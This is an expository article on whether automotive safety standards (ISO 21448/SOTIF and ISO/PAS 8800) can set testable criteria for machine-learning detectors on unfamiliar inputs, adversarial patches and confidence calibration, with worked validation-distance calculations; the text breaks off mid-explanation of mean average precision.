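# Whether SOTIF-style safety standards can check machine learning for out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples and calibrated uncertainty

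## What SOTIF covers, and the three properties in question

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is an international standard for road vehicles that rely on sensors and complex software to make sense of their surroundings. It defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation it is in. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current 181-page edition in June 2022. The standard applies to emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, and many of these systems now use machine learning to recognise objects in camera images. It is an open question whether the standard's method, which works through hazards and traffic scenarios, can separate an acceptable learned model from an unacceptable one.

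In its definitions, ISO (2022) gives the example of a car on a highway whose automated emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. No part has failed. The camera delivers a clear picture, the computer runs its program correctly and the brakes work. But a driver following too closely could run into the back of the car.

### Faults, insufficiencies and attacks

Carmakers already had a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, the ISO 26262 series. It deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards caused by malfunctions, whether from a random hardware failure or a mistake in design or code. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe and look for ways the car might depart from it. This approach misses the hazard in the braking car, because the designers intended the car to brake for whatever the detector classifies as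 a vehicle.

ISO 21448 covers that gap. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attackers. ISO developed it with SAE International, an engineering association. The standard, *Road Vehicles* (SAE International, 2021), contains requirements for cybersecurity processes and defines a common language for managing cybersecurity risk, but doesn't prescribe any particular technology. Hard braking could fall under any of the three standards, depending on its cause. In the table below, the road sign is ISO's example and the other two are illustrations.

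| Standard | Causes it covers | How the car might come to brake |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 series | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A damaged circuit sends a false distance reading |
| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies, and misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee | The detector takes a road sign for a vehicle |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities | An intruder sends a braking command over the car's network |

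The standards overlap more than the table shows. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a kind of systematic fault, but justifies the separate standard because the remedies differ. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that this separation burdens developers, who must keep two sets of activities and documents consistent. Foreseeable misuse also falls partly under both safety standards. But ISO's overview table clearly assigns "functional insufficiencies of artificial intelligence-based algorithms" to ISO 21448 alone, and that standard's scope clause explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats.

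SOTIF came out of the revision of ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. According to *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, the revision showed that the failure-oriented approach was not enough, because the limits of a piece of equipment could violate a safety goal even when nothing in the vehicle had failed. The new material was originally to be Part 14 of ISO 26262, but its scope and complexity delayed the revision so much that it became a separate document, according to *Rethinking Autonomous Vehicle Functional Safety Standards*, a trade-press article from Automotive IQ.

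ISO published the first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019 as a Publicly Available Specification. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes such a specification as a document close to a planned standard, which ISO issues early to meet a market need and must convert into a full standard or withdraw within six years. The 2019 version covered levels 1 and 2 of the SAE automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5, according to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019). At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. From level 3, the system also watches the road, and at level 5 it does so everywhere. The full standard replaced the specification in 2022, extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, and added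 a clause on what a maker must do once customers are using the function. A second edition of the standard entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, and its scope statement still excludes cybersecurity threats.

### The standard's terms

ISO divides SOTIF's central term, functional insufficiency, into two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or error in the description of what the system should do. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that was left out of the specification, so the system cannot process it properly. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's short range or, for the braking car, a classifier's low accuracy.

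Both kinds count as functional insufficiencies only if they contribute to hazardous behaviour, or leave the system unable to prevent or detect a foreseeable misuse (for example, a camera that should notice an inattentive driver but does not). Until analysts have established that link, ISO calls the weakness a "potential" functional insufficiency. A machine learning model's poor score on a laboratory test is therefore only a potential insufficiency, and someone still has to show how the weakness could make the vehicle do something dangerous.

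A triggering condition is the specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency. For the braking car, it is whatever makes the classifier misidentify the sign, perhaps the sign's size, its position or the light on it. This condition activates the classifier's weakness, and the classifier reports a vehicle where there is none. ISO calls this wrong output an output insufficiency. It contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole car, but harm also requires other circumstances, in this case another car close behind and a driver who cannot react in time. If the car brakes only when camera and radar both detect a vehicle, the camera's error has no effect unless the radar is wrong too. ISO calls weaknesses that matter only in combination multiple-point functional insufficiencies.

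The operational design domain (ODD) consists of the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". ISO adds that "designed" here means "specified". The conditions can concern place, time, weather or the state of the vehicle, including its speed. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system that operates only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather.

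### Why a trained detector has no specification to check against

An image detector takes the pixels of a camera frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "vehicle" or "stop sign" and a score between 0 and 1. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. People draw a box around every object in a large collection of images and label it. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs come close to the human labels. Delseny and colleagues write the training set as pairs (*xᵢ*, *uᵢ*), where *xᵢ* is an input and *uᵢ* its label. Training searches for parameters *θ* that bring a function *h_θ* as close as possible to a target function. The target is unknown, since nobody has a formula that takes in pixels and returns the right boxes, so developers use examples to learn a function instead.

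Conventional software is much easier to inspect than a learned model. A requirement might state that the car must brake when the gap ahead falls below a certain distance, and an engineer can find the lines of code that implement it and test them. ISO 26262 builds on this kind of traceability, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) counts 83 methods that the series requires for software. Very few people would know how to write the corresponding requirement for a detector. The National Academies ask how one would specify, in terms a computer could check, that an image contains a car.

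In practice the training data take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete, since no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. What the model learns from them may differ from what its developers intended. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, a shortcut its training images evidently did not rule out. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, add in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that two networks can perform equally well on the measure used in training and have completely different weak points. They also see the lack of an explicit specification as a virtue, because it makes deep learning usable on problems that nobody can specify in detail. That seems right, but it means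 safety engineers have to rely on statistical tests in place of requirements.

### Three properties of a learned model

The properties at issue are a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, its resistance to deliberate manipulation, and the honesty of its confidence scores.

An **out-of-distribution (OOD) input** is one unlike those the model was trained on. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that orders drivers to stop but resembles nothing in the training set. If the detector fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive on. If it mistakes the sign for another that also means stop, the car stops and no hazard follows. Also, not every unfamiliar input is difficult.

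A car can stay within the ODD its maker has set and still meet out-of-distribution inputs, which its detector has not been prepared to handle. An ODD is a written list of road types, weather and hours of the day, while the model receives pixels. A new camera or an aging sensor changes the pixels without changing anything on that list. The road is also what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of vehicles and objects appear even when the system is well within its ODD.

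An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often only slightly, to make the model get it wrong. In the driving example from Abrecht and colleagues, a specially made patch placed in the scene at an intersection makes the detector systematically miss an ordinary stop sign, so the car may fail to stop. The National Academies report that research groups have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. Such a patch is hard to assign to one standard. Placing it is a deliberate act, which suggests cybersecurity, but whoever placed it never touched the car's electronics. The Bosch engineers treat it as a SOTIF triggering condition.

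**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. When a well-calibrated detector labels objects with 90% confidence, 90% of those labels are correct. A car's planning software can use this confidence to decide how to drive. In an example from the National Academies, the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, so the sensible response is to approach slowly until it can. If the detector instead gave the object a wrong label with high confidence, the software would have no such reason to slow down. Abrecht and colleagues regard poor calibration as typical of deep neural networks unless developers explicitly correct for it. They also warn against reading the usual confidence score as the probability that a label is right. That score comes from a formula called softmax, which divides a total of 1 among a fixed list of classes. If the list has no class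 for unknown objects, the formula still divides the full total among the known classes when such an object appears.

The properties overlap but are not the same. Heavy fog or a new type of delivery vehicle may be unfamiliar to a model even when no one is trying to deceive it. An adversarial image may look ordinary to a person, since the change can be a slight alteration of pixel values. A detector could handle fog well and fail on an adversarial image, or the reverse.

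Good calibration does not show that a detector can handle out-of-distribution inputs or adversarial examples, because calibration is an average over the test images. In an invented example, a detector makes 10,000 detections, each with 90% confidence, and 9,000 are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. If 100 of those detections came from unfamiliar scenes and only 20 of them were correct, the other 9,900 were correct 8,980 times, or 90.7%. The average almost completely hides the failure on unfamiliar scenes. If the test contained no adversarial images, its result provides no information about them. Abrecht and colleagues also note that calibration gets worse on data from outside the training distribution, so the confidence scores are least reliable in the scenes where they would be most useful.

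### The question for a hazard-analysis standard

In the introduction to the standard, ISO says that hazardous behaviour can be caused by a function's inability to perceive its environment correctly or by a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. Unfamiliar inputs and misleading confidence scores therefore fall within the subject of the standard wherever they could make a car behave dangerously. It is doubtful whether deliberate manipulation does too.

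Being within scope is a weak condition, though. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* noted in 2018 that the SOTIF draft covered performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, but had no specific requirements for developing the software. ISO has since reworked the text, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* makes a related complaint about the 2022 edition. It says that for level 3 and above, ISO suggests breaking down a numerical risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance that engineers can verify for each component, but is vague about how to do it.

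Suppose a supplier offers a carmaker two detectors with the same average accuracy. One gives confident wrong answers on signs it has never seen, and the other gives such signs a low score. The carmaker's analysts could describe the same scenario for both, in which the detector misreads an unfamiliar stop sign and the car fails to stop. They would need a measurable criterion to accept one detector and reject the other. It would have to specify a quantity, the population of inputs on which to measure it, a threshold, and why meeting the threshold keeps the risk acceptable. The dispute is over whether ISO 21448, alone or together with newer documents such as ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, provides such a criterion for any of the three properties, or whether analysts must devise their own.

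## How a SOTIF analysis turns a hazard into a pass-or-fail test

ISO 21448 leads a carmaker to a pass-or-fail test of the whole vehicle. Engineers describe what a function should do, work out how it could behave dangerously on the road, decide how often that can be allowed to happen, and test whether the car stays below that rate. Clauses 5 to 13 set out these steps. They are "normative", which means a company must follow them to claim conformity with the standard, while annexes marked "informative" only offer guidance.

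Regulators also rely on this process. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) note in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that UN Regulation No. 157, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. German rules for autonomous vehicles require a state-of-the-art safety assessment, and compliance with ISO 21448 is enough to meet that requirement.

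### Four areas of scenarios

ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The table gives illustrative examples for a car whose emergency braking relies on a camera.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: an ordinary roadside sign that the detector reads correctly | Area 2: a large overhead sign that testers have seen the detector take for a vehicle |
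| Unknown | Area 4: a new type of sign that nobody considered and the detector happens to read correctly | Area 3: a sign carried on a trailer, which nobody considered and which makes the car brake |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as evaluating and reducing the risk in both hazardous areas. When testers come across the trailer, the scenario moves from unknown to known. If engineers then change the system so that the car no longer brakes for the trailer, the scenario becomes harmless. Delseny and colleagues consider the explicit treatment of unknown hazardous scenarios the new part of SOTIF, because it allows for situations missing from the training data.

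A hazardous scenario is unknown if the developers are unaware of it, whereas an input is out-of-distribution if it falls outside what the training set covers. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) comes close to equating the two when it gives samples from outside the training distribution as its example of the unknown and unsafe. But developers may know that roadworks use temporary signs and still have no training images of them. The detector may also fail, for reasons nobody foresaw, in a scene that closely resembles its training images. A company could therefore make good progress on unknown scenarios without measuring how its detector behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

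### The clauses in order

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf et al., 2025) summarises a process in which engineers revise a design until its remaining risk looks acceptable, and only then test it for release. The process starts with specification and design (Clause 5), where engineers write down what the function should do, which components it uses, its known performance limits and how the design copes with them. For emergency braking, the specification might give the speed range, the roles of camera and radar, and the distance beyond which the camera becomes unreliable.

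Analysts use this specification to identify hazards (Clause 6). They ask how the vehicle could behave dangerously even if everything works as specified, and they don't limit the search to the ODD. For example, a car with emergency braking could brake when it shouldn't. The analysts may drop a hazardous behaviour only if each hazard it creates is either controllable in general or harmless. Unwanted braking can cause a rear-end collision, which is neither, so they keep it.

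This filter is coarser than the one in ISO 26262, which combines grades for severity, exposure and controllability into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level that determines how rigorous the development has to be. Under ISO 21448, developers check only whether severity and controllability are zero, and they don't consider exposure in this evaluation. Putze and colleagues argue that one could see this as a regression, and that a change of this size needs a rationale, which they could not find in the standard. Developers can still use the finer scales. For example, *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which presents an error model for AI-based driving systems, grades all three factors and estimates severity from the change in speed during a crash.

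The second product of Clause 6 is an acceptance criterion for each hazardous behaviour that remains. ISO lists several accepted ways to justify one:

- The company reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- The new system is at least as good overall as a comparable existing one.
- The system prevents more harm than it causes, which engineers call a positive risk balance.
- The added risk stays small compared with the lowest natural death rate in the population.

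A criterion can be a number, such as a maximum crash rate for each level of severity, but it doesn't have to be. ISO, for example, compares an unwanted steering correction with the push of a side wind, which drivers are known to handle. Putze and colleagues report that none of the clauses on hazards, causes or test strategy requires a company to quantify its risk. The mandatory "shall" statements appear only in the short list of objectives that opens each clause, and Putze and colleagues find them more abstract than those in ISO 26262 or the aviation standards.

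Once analysts have the hazards and acceptance criteria, they look for causes (Clause 7). They list potential functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that could activate them, using expert knowledge and, optionally, more formal methods. They then judge whether the design is safe enough as it stands. It passes if the residual risk is below the acceptance criteria and no known scenario "could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users". Without the last condition, a design could pass because its average risk is low even though it endangers one group, for instance if the car brakes properly for everyone except motorcyclists.

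If the design does not pass, engineers modify it (Clause 8). They might fit a better sensor, restrict the function to lower speeds, have the system hand control to the driver in difficult situations, or make misuse harder. They then update the specification and start the analysis again.

Once the design passes, engineers plan the tests (Clause 9). They choose methods, set a validation target for each and explain why meeting those targets would show that the acceptance criteria are met. For known scenarios (Clause 10), they check sensing, planning and actuation separately, then the integrated system. A learned detector is part of sensing, so it is tested separately from planning and actuation. For unknown scenarios (Clause 11), the recommended methods include exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet tests.

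Reviewers then assemble the results into an argument that the function is safe enough, and they recommend for or against release (Clause 12). After release, the company monitors cars in the field (Clause 13), partly to check its estimate of the residual risk.

### From an accident statistic to a test distance

When the car brakes because it misread a road sign, the needless braking is the hazardous behaviour. ISO places two steps between this behaviour and an injury. The first is the hazard, the potential for a rear-end collision. The second is the hazardous event, in which the hazard occurs in a traffic situation where it can cause harm, such as when another car is following closely.

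Testers have to count instances of "hazardous behaviour", but Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines the term. They suggest "behavior of the functionality which can lead to a hazard". A test team needs a more exact definition, such as braking harder than a stated force for longer than a stated time. ISO allows physical parameters of that kind to form part of an acceptance criterion.

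Annex C of the standard, which is informative, uses unwanted emergency braking to show how a company can derive a number. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. Its premise is that unwanted braking by the system should be no more likely than rear-end collisions caused by people. The average distance between such collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*

where *M* is the distance all vehicles travel in a year and *A* is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. All the figures that follow are invented round numbers. In a country where vehicles travel 500 billion km a year and have 100,000 rear-end collisions with injuries, *B* is 5 million km. The annex recommends taking the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes *B* longer and the criterion stricter. A company can also add a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the acceptance criterion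 *A*_H becomes one injury collision per 10 million km.

This is a limit on a rate of harm, and the company still has to decide what test result would demonstrate it. Annex C assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. If a car's true rate is exactly *A*_H, the chance that it covers a distance *τ* without any event is e^(−*A*_H × *τ*). The company wants a car at or above the limit to have at most a small chance *α* of passing by luck, so it needs a distance of

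*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*_H

For *α* = 5%, −ln(*α*) is about 3, so the test distance is 30 million km. If the company counts every unwanted braking as though it caused an injury, the car must drive the whole distance without a single unwanted braking.

That assumption is very cautious, since most unwanted braking hurts no one. The annex therefore lets a company work backwards from harm to a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, *R*_HB:

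*R*_HB = *A*_H / (*P*(E|HB) × *P*(C|E) × *P*(S|C))

*P*(E|HB) is the probability that the circumstances make the behaviour dangerous, here that another car is close behind. *P*(C|E) is the probability that people cannot control the situation, and *P*(S|C) is the probability that the outcome is severe enough to count. Suppose a car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. The product is 0.01, so one unwanted braking in 100 causes an injury. The tolerable rate rises to one unwanted braking per 100,000 km, and the test distance falls to 300,000 km.

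The car passes if it covers the validation target of 300,000 km without unwanted braking. If it brakes once without cause, it fails, and the company may not keep driving to improve the average, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. The company can use a plan that allows one such event, but it has to choose that plan in advance and drive about 474,000 km. Far rarer harms require far longer test distances, which are often impractical.

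Putze and colleagues find three flaws in the annex's formula. First, its probabilities leave out conditions that they should include, since the severity of a collision depends on how the car behaved and on whether the driver behind could react. Second, it considers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. In their example, a truck ahead has sheets of ice on its roof. An automated car that cannot see the ice may follow too closely and be hit when it falls. Another may swerve in response to falling ice and collide with a vehicle in the next lane or with the ice itself. The company would have to add up the risk from every path. Third, the annex assumes the probabilities are known from field data, but they can depend on the system. A car that usually takes motorways will follow trucks more often than one that avoids motorways.

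The assumption that events are independent also looks doubtful for a learned detector. If the detector misreads one sign on a commuter route, the car may brake there every morning. A test on other roads would miss the problem, and a test on that road would count the same weakness repeatedly. The company therefore has to show that its test routes cover the relevant scenarios, because the formula does not establish this.

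Another part of Annex C gives a target that relates more directly to the detector. It splits the rate of hazardous behaviour into how often a triggering condition occurs and how likely the car is to behave hazardously when it does. In the invented example, suppose that every 10 km the car passes a sign it could mistake for a vehicle. To stay within one unwanted braking per 100,000 km, it may brake for at most one such sign in 10,000. The company can estimate the two quantities separately. If it is 97.5% confident in each estimate, it can be at least 95% confident in the combined rate.

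Betschinske and colleagues describe a related study of emergency braking that counted false collision predictions, cases in which the system wrongly expected a crash. The decision logic suppresses some of these predictions, so they occur more often than false braking and a test can measure their rate sooner. But the share that leads to braking depends on the system, and Betschinske and colleagues know of no established method for adjusting a value measured on an earlier system. A detector's errors are even less directly linked to false braking, because a single wrong box in one camera frame does not necessarily lead to a false collision prediction.

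### Where the standard mentions machine learning

The ISO standard names machine learning in its Introduction, includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope, and gives some guidance on the subject. According to *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by engineers at the self-driving truck developer Torc, the standard calls for a search for potential insufficiencies in the "specification of machine learning" and in "measurement data for machine learning". The engineers add that Annex D describes an analysis of how developers train a model before it goes into a car. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, gives the title of section D.2 as "Implications for Machine Learning". The annex is informative and takes up 20 of the standard's 181 pages, some of them on other subjects such as communication between vehicles and infrastructure. The standard's bibliography includes research on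 uncertainty in deep learning and on explaining opaque models.

Some of this guidance goes back to the first version (ISO, 2019), which included an informative Annex G, "Implications for off-line training". *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) notes that this annex presents a training process but no specific criteria.

ISO 21448 therefore does mention machine learning. ISO published the standard in 2022, but *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) incorrectly describes it as still in development. The same paper states that the software community has not developed standards for machine learning. A fairer complaint is that these passages direct analysts to look for weaknesses in a model's specification, data and training but don't set a pass mark. Mohseni and colleagues wrote that the 2019 version "treats the ML models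 as a black box" and suggests improving their performance and robustness, which is itself a hard research problem.

Developers have already turned to methods outside SOTIF for help with the model itself. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case for a learned component that detects pedestrians for an emergency braking system. It presents SOTIF together with AMLAS, a separate method for arguing that a machine learning component is safe.

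### What the process leaves open for a detector

The table compares the braking example with a supplier's sign detector on each of the four parts of a measurable criterion.

| Part of the criterion | Unwanted braking by the car | Errors of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Unwanted braking events per kilometre | Open: perhaps the share of signs misread, or misread with high confidence |
| Test population | Scenarios the car can reasonably be expected to meet in its lifetime | Open: which images, and how many unfamiliar or manipulated ones |
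| Threshold | One event per 100,000 km, from accident statistics and a safety factor | Open: depends on how errors turn into braking |
| Link to harm | Probabilities that a car is close behind, its driver cannot react and someone is hurt | Partly supplied: the company can start from a tolerable braking rate, but must show which errors cause braking |

The process can supply all four parts for the vehicle, although the calculation comes from an informative annex and a company may choose a qualitative criterion instead. For the detector, the process provides for component testing and partly links the detector's errors to harm, but the company has to choose the quantity to measure, the images and the threshold.

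A vehicle test cannot fill this gap on its own. Suppose a carmaker compares two detectors that differ only on signs they have never seen. One confidently reports a vehicle and makes the car brake, while the other gives a low score and lets the car continue safely. If such signs appear once per million kilometres, a 300,000 km test has a 74% chance of meeting none, and both cars could easily pass. By the standard's logic, both should pass, because one unwanted braking per million kilometres is well within the tolerable rate. But if the road authority then introduces a new sign that the car meets every 100 km, the overconfident detector will cause unwanted braking 1,000 times as often as the criterion allows. Field monitoring under Clause 13 should reveal the problem, but only after it has affected customers.

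The test result depended on both the detector's weakness and the mix of signs on the road. To predict how the detector would handle a different mix, the carmaker would have needed to test it separately on unfamiliar signs. Calibration also needs a separate measurement, since a test that counts braking events need not look at the detector's confidence scores. Manipulated signs fit the calculation even less well, because their frequency depends on what people decide to do and there is little reason to assume a constant rate.

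### Two criticisms, and the case for leaving metrics open

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Rick Salay and Krzysztof Czarnecki criticized the 2018 SOTIF draft for having no requirements for developing software. They also showed why a carmaker could not simply borrow the requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262. That standard assumes that sufficiently rigorous development keeps software errors acceptably rare, and it doesn't require engineers to measure how often they occur. Much of this rigour consists of checking code against a specification. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how many of the recommended methods would still apply, weighting each by how strongly ISO 26262 recommends it. About half of the verification and testing methods remain usable if the software is readable but has no specification. If there is a specification but the model is opaque, 97% of the testing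 methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods, which include inspecting the code. An image detector usually has neither a full specification nor a readable implementation. Testing is the more promising route, but a tester still needs to know what counts as a pass.

The 2022 edition only partly addresses their complaint about the draft. It includes guidance on machine learning, but in an informative annex. Putze et al. and Betschinske et al. both worked through the edition's clauses on risk and validation, and neither reports a required performance level for a learned component.

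Koopman and Widen (2024) object in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 21448 expects developers to complete their specifications well enough before the first release to remove unreasonable risk. The standard allows for later improvements, but it presumes that the car is acceptably safe when it goes on sale. Reaching that level of safety before release may not be possible if most of the risk comes from a heavy tail, meaning a very large number of hazards that are each extremely rare. Learned models make this worse, because a model may fail to account for an important feature that is missing from its training data. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the model might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

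This could defeat a developer. Suppose a car has 10,000 different weaknesses, and each makes it brake without cause once per 100 million km. Together they cause one unwanted braking every 10,000 km, ten times the tolerable rate in the earlier example. A 300,000 km test turns up about 30 events, nearly all with different causes. Fixing all those causes removes about 0.3% of the risk, so the next test turns up about 30 more events. Retraining might cure many similar weaknesses at once, but the developer couldn't count on it.

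The validation target works in this example, since the car keeps failing to meet it. A target for the total rate of unwanted braking works even if nobody has listed the causes, as long as the test drives represent real traffic. Koopman and Widen's objection is therefore strongest against the part of the process that searches for hazards and fixes them one at a time. It also applies to companies that choose a qualitative criterion, because they may have no total rate from which to tell that their list of causes is incomplete.

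Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to contain metrics for particular technologies. ISO describes the document as a "general argument framework and guidance". Work on it began in 2016 and ended in 2022, and a detector metric chosen at the start might have been out of date by the end. The standard also has to cover radar, laser scanners and conventional software, and the same metric would make little sense for them. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves even more to the developer. Koopman and Widen explain that whoever writes the safety case has to define "safe" and argue that the vehicle meets that definition.

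This is a good reason not to write a particular accuracy score into ISO 21448, even if fixed thresholds might suit more specialised documents. It is a weaker reason for letting developers state no criterion for the model at all. For the vehicle, ISO already asks companies to choose their own acceptance criterion and validation target and to justify the connection between them. It could ask the same for a learned component without naming a metric. A supplier of sign detectors would then have to state which errors it counts, on which signs, how many it allows and how they could lead to unwanted braking. The carmaker could dispute any of this before putting the detector in a car.

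## What the newer AI safety standards ask for

In December 2024, ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800, which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists many of its requirements. To follow it, a company has to derive and justify safety requirements for the AI system and test the AI components against them. Each test case "shall include pass/fail criteria", so a supplier of sign detectors has to write down what counts as a pass.

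The company still sets its own criteria for passing. ISO explains in the introduction that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a standard to give detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument, a structured case that its AI system is safe, using principles set out in the document.

ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to systems that ISO 21448 leaves out because they don't need to make sense of their surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a model that estimates the charge left in a car battery, where a wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in an extreme case, thermal runaway.

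Like the first version of the SOTIF standard, ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. ISO has also abandoned two preliminary projects for follow-on documents, 8800-1 and 8800-2, dropping the second on 16 March 2026.

### How a company derives requirements for the model

The process starts with safety requirements that other engineers have already written for the vehicle. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis out of ISO/PAS 8800 because ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard is meant to cover it. The AI team then defines the inputs the system has to handle and turns the vehicle requirements into requirements for the model. Next, the team collects data, trains the model and tests it, first alone and then in the surrounding system. After release, the company monitors the model and reassesses its safety argument.

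According to Hawkins, the team must also tell the engineers of the surrounding system if the AI system does not fully meet its requirements, or meets them for only part of the input space. If a detector fails in dense fog, for example, those engineers could restrict the car to clearer weather or add a second sensor.

Clause 9 covers how to derive the model's requirements. Ansys' *Safety of AI/ML Systems in Road Vehicles* (2026), an article from a vendor of software for this work, says engineers can work down from the vehicle's hazard analysis or up from general properties of a model, such as robustness and the ability to generalise. According to Hawkins, each refined requirement must trace back either to a vehicle requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. Tracing requirements to possible causes suits the three properties well.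 For example, a team could derive a requirement from the possibility that the detector may be confidently wrong about signs it has never seen.

It is less clear whether a team has to do so. No heading in the document's table of contents names out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples or calibration. The closest are 9.5.2, on refined requirements "to manage uncertainty", and 9.5.5, about a page on metrics, measurements and threshold design. Annex D has two pages on safety-related properties and Annex H has five on typical performance metrics, but both annexes are informative, meaning they set no requirements. Uncertainty can also mean much more than a model's confidence scores. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) separates the general uncertainty of an open world from uncertainties specific to AI, such as whether a dataset covers the input space well enough.

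The evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 covers out-of-distribution inputs is stronger than the evidence that it covers adversarial examples or calibrated uncertainty. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes a run-time monitor for AI components, describes the standard as directly addressing the unpredictability of learned components on out-of-distribution inputs. Skoglund and colleagues mention detecting such inputs as an aid to validation. Their examples of test methods for AI also include searches that generate difficult test cases using a model's gradients, which show how the output changes as the input changes. Researchers construct many adversarial examples in the same way. A company could therefore test both kinds of input under ISO/PAS 8800, but it would have to choose to do so.

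According to Hawkins, the test cases have to verify the requirements "within the specified input space", so how a supplier defines that space matters as much as the threshold. If the supplier defines it as all the signs in the current national catalogue, a detector could pass every required test without anyone checking how it handles signs that the road authority introduces later. If the definition also includes "signs not in the catalogue", the supplier has to test those too.

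The link to harm is the weakest of the four parts. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates or other targets for the AI component. But those two older standards leave companies to work out the targets themselves.

### A stop sign in 95% of frames

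Hawkins, of the University of York, worked through an example for the British standards body BSI in which a detector draws boxes around traffic signs in a car's camera images and names the signs. Engineers start with a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, which comes from an analysis based on ISO 26262. From that and the number of stop signs the car will meet over that distance, they calculate the maximum acceptable probability of missing any one sign.

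The detector sees each sign in many frames as the car approaches. The engineers therefore ask how many frames must show the sign before the car can respond safely, and how far away it has to start braking at its top speed on a bad road. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
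- Where there is no stop sign, it must not "detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

This is much more specific than anything ISO 21448 provides for a detector, and it rightly starts from missed signs on the road and works back to a requirement on frames. But Hawkins doesn't give the permitted number of misses or the calculation that turns it into 95%. That calculation would need care, because a rate per frame doesn't determine the rate of missed signs. The failures may all fall on the same few signs.

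The second requirement is ambiguous. It may mean that the detector has to be correct in more than 99% of frames without a sign, or that it must never report a nonexistent sign with more than 99% confidence. Under the latter reading, a detector could report any number of false signs at 98% confidence and still comply. The requirement would then only make sense if the confidence scores were calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the detector is right.

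### What a mean average precision of 0.90 measures

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a single score for the model, the mean average precision (mAP), which builds on three simpler quantities. *Precision* is the share of the detector's reports that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the signs present that it finds. The *intersection over union* is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. A box counts as being in the right place, and the report as correct, if this ratio exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5.

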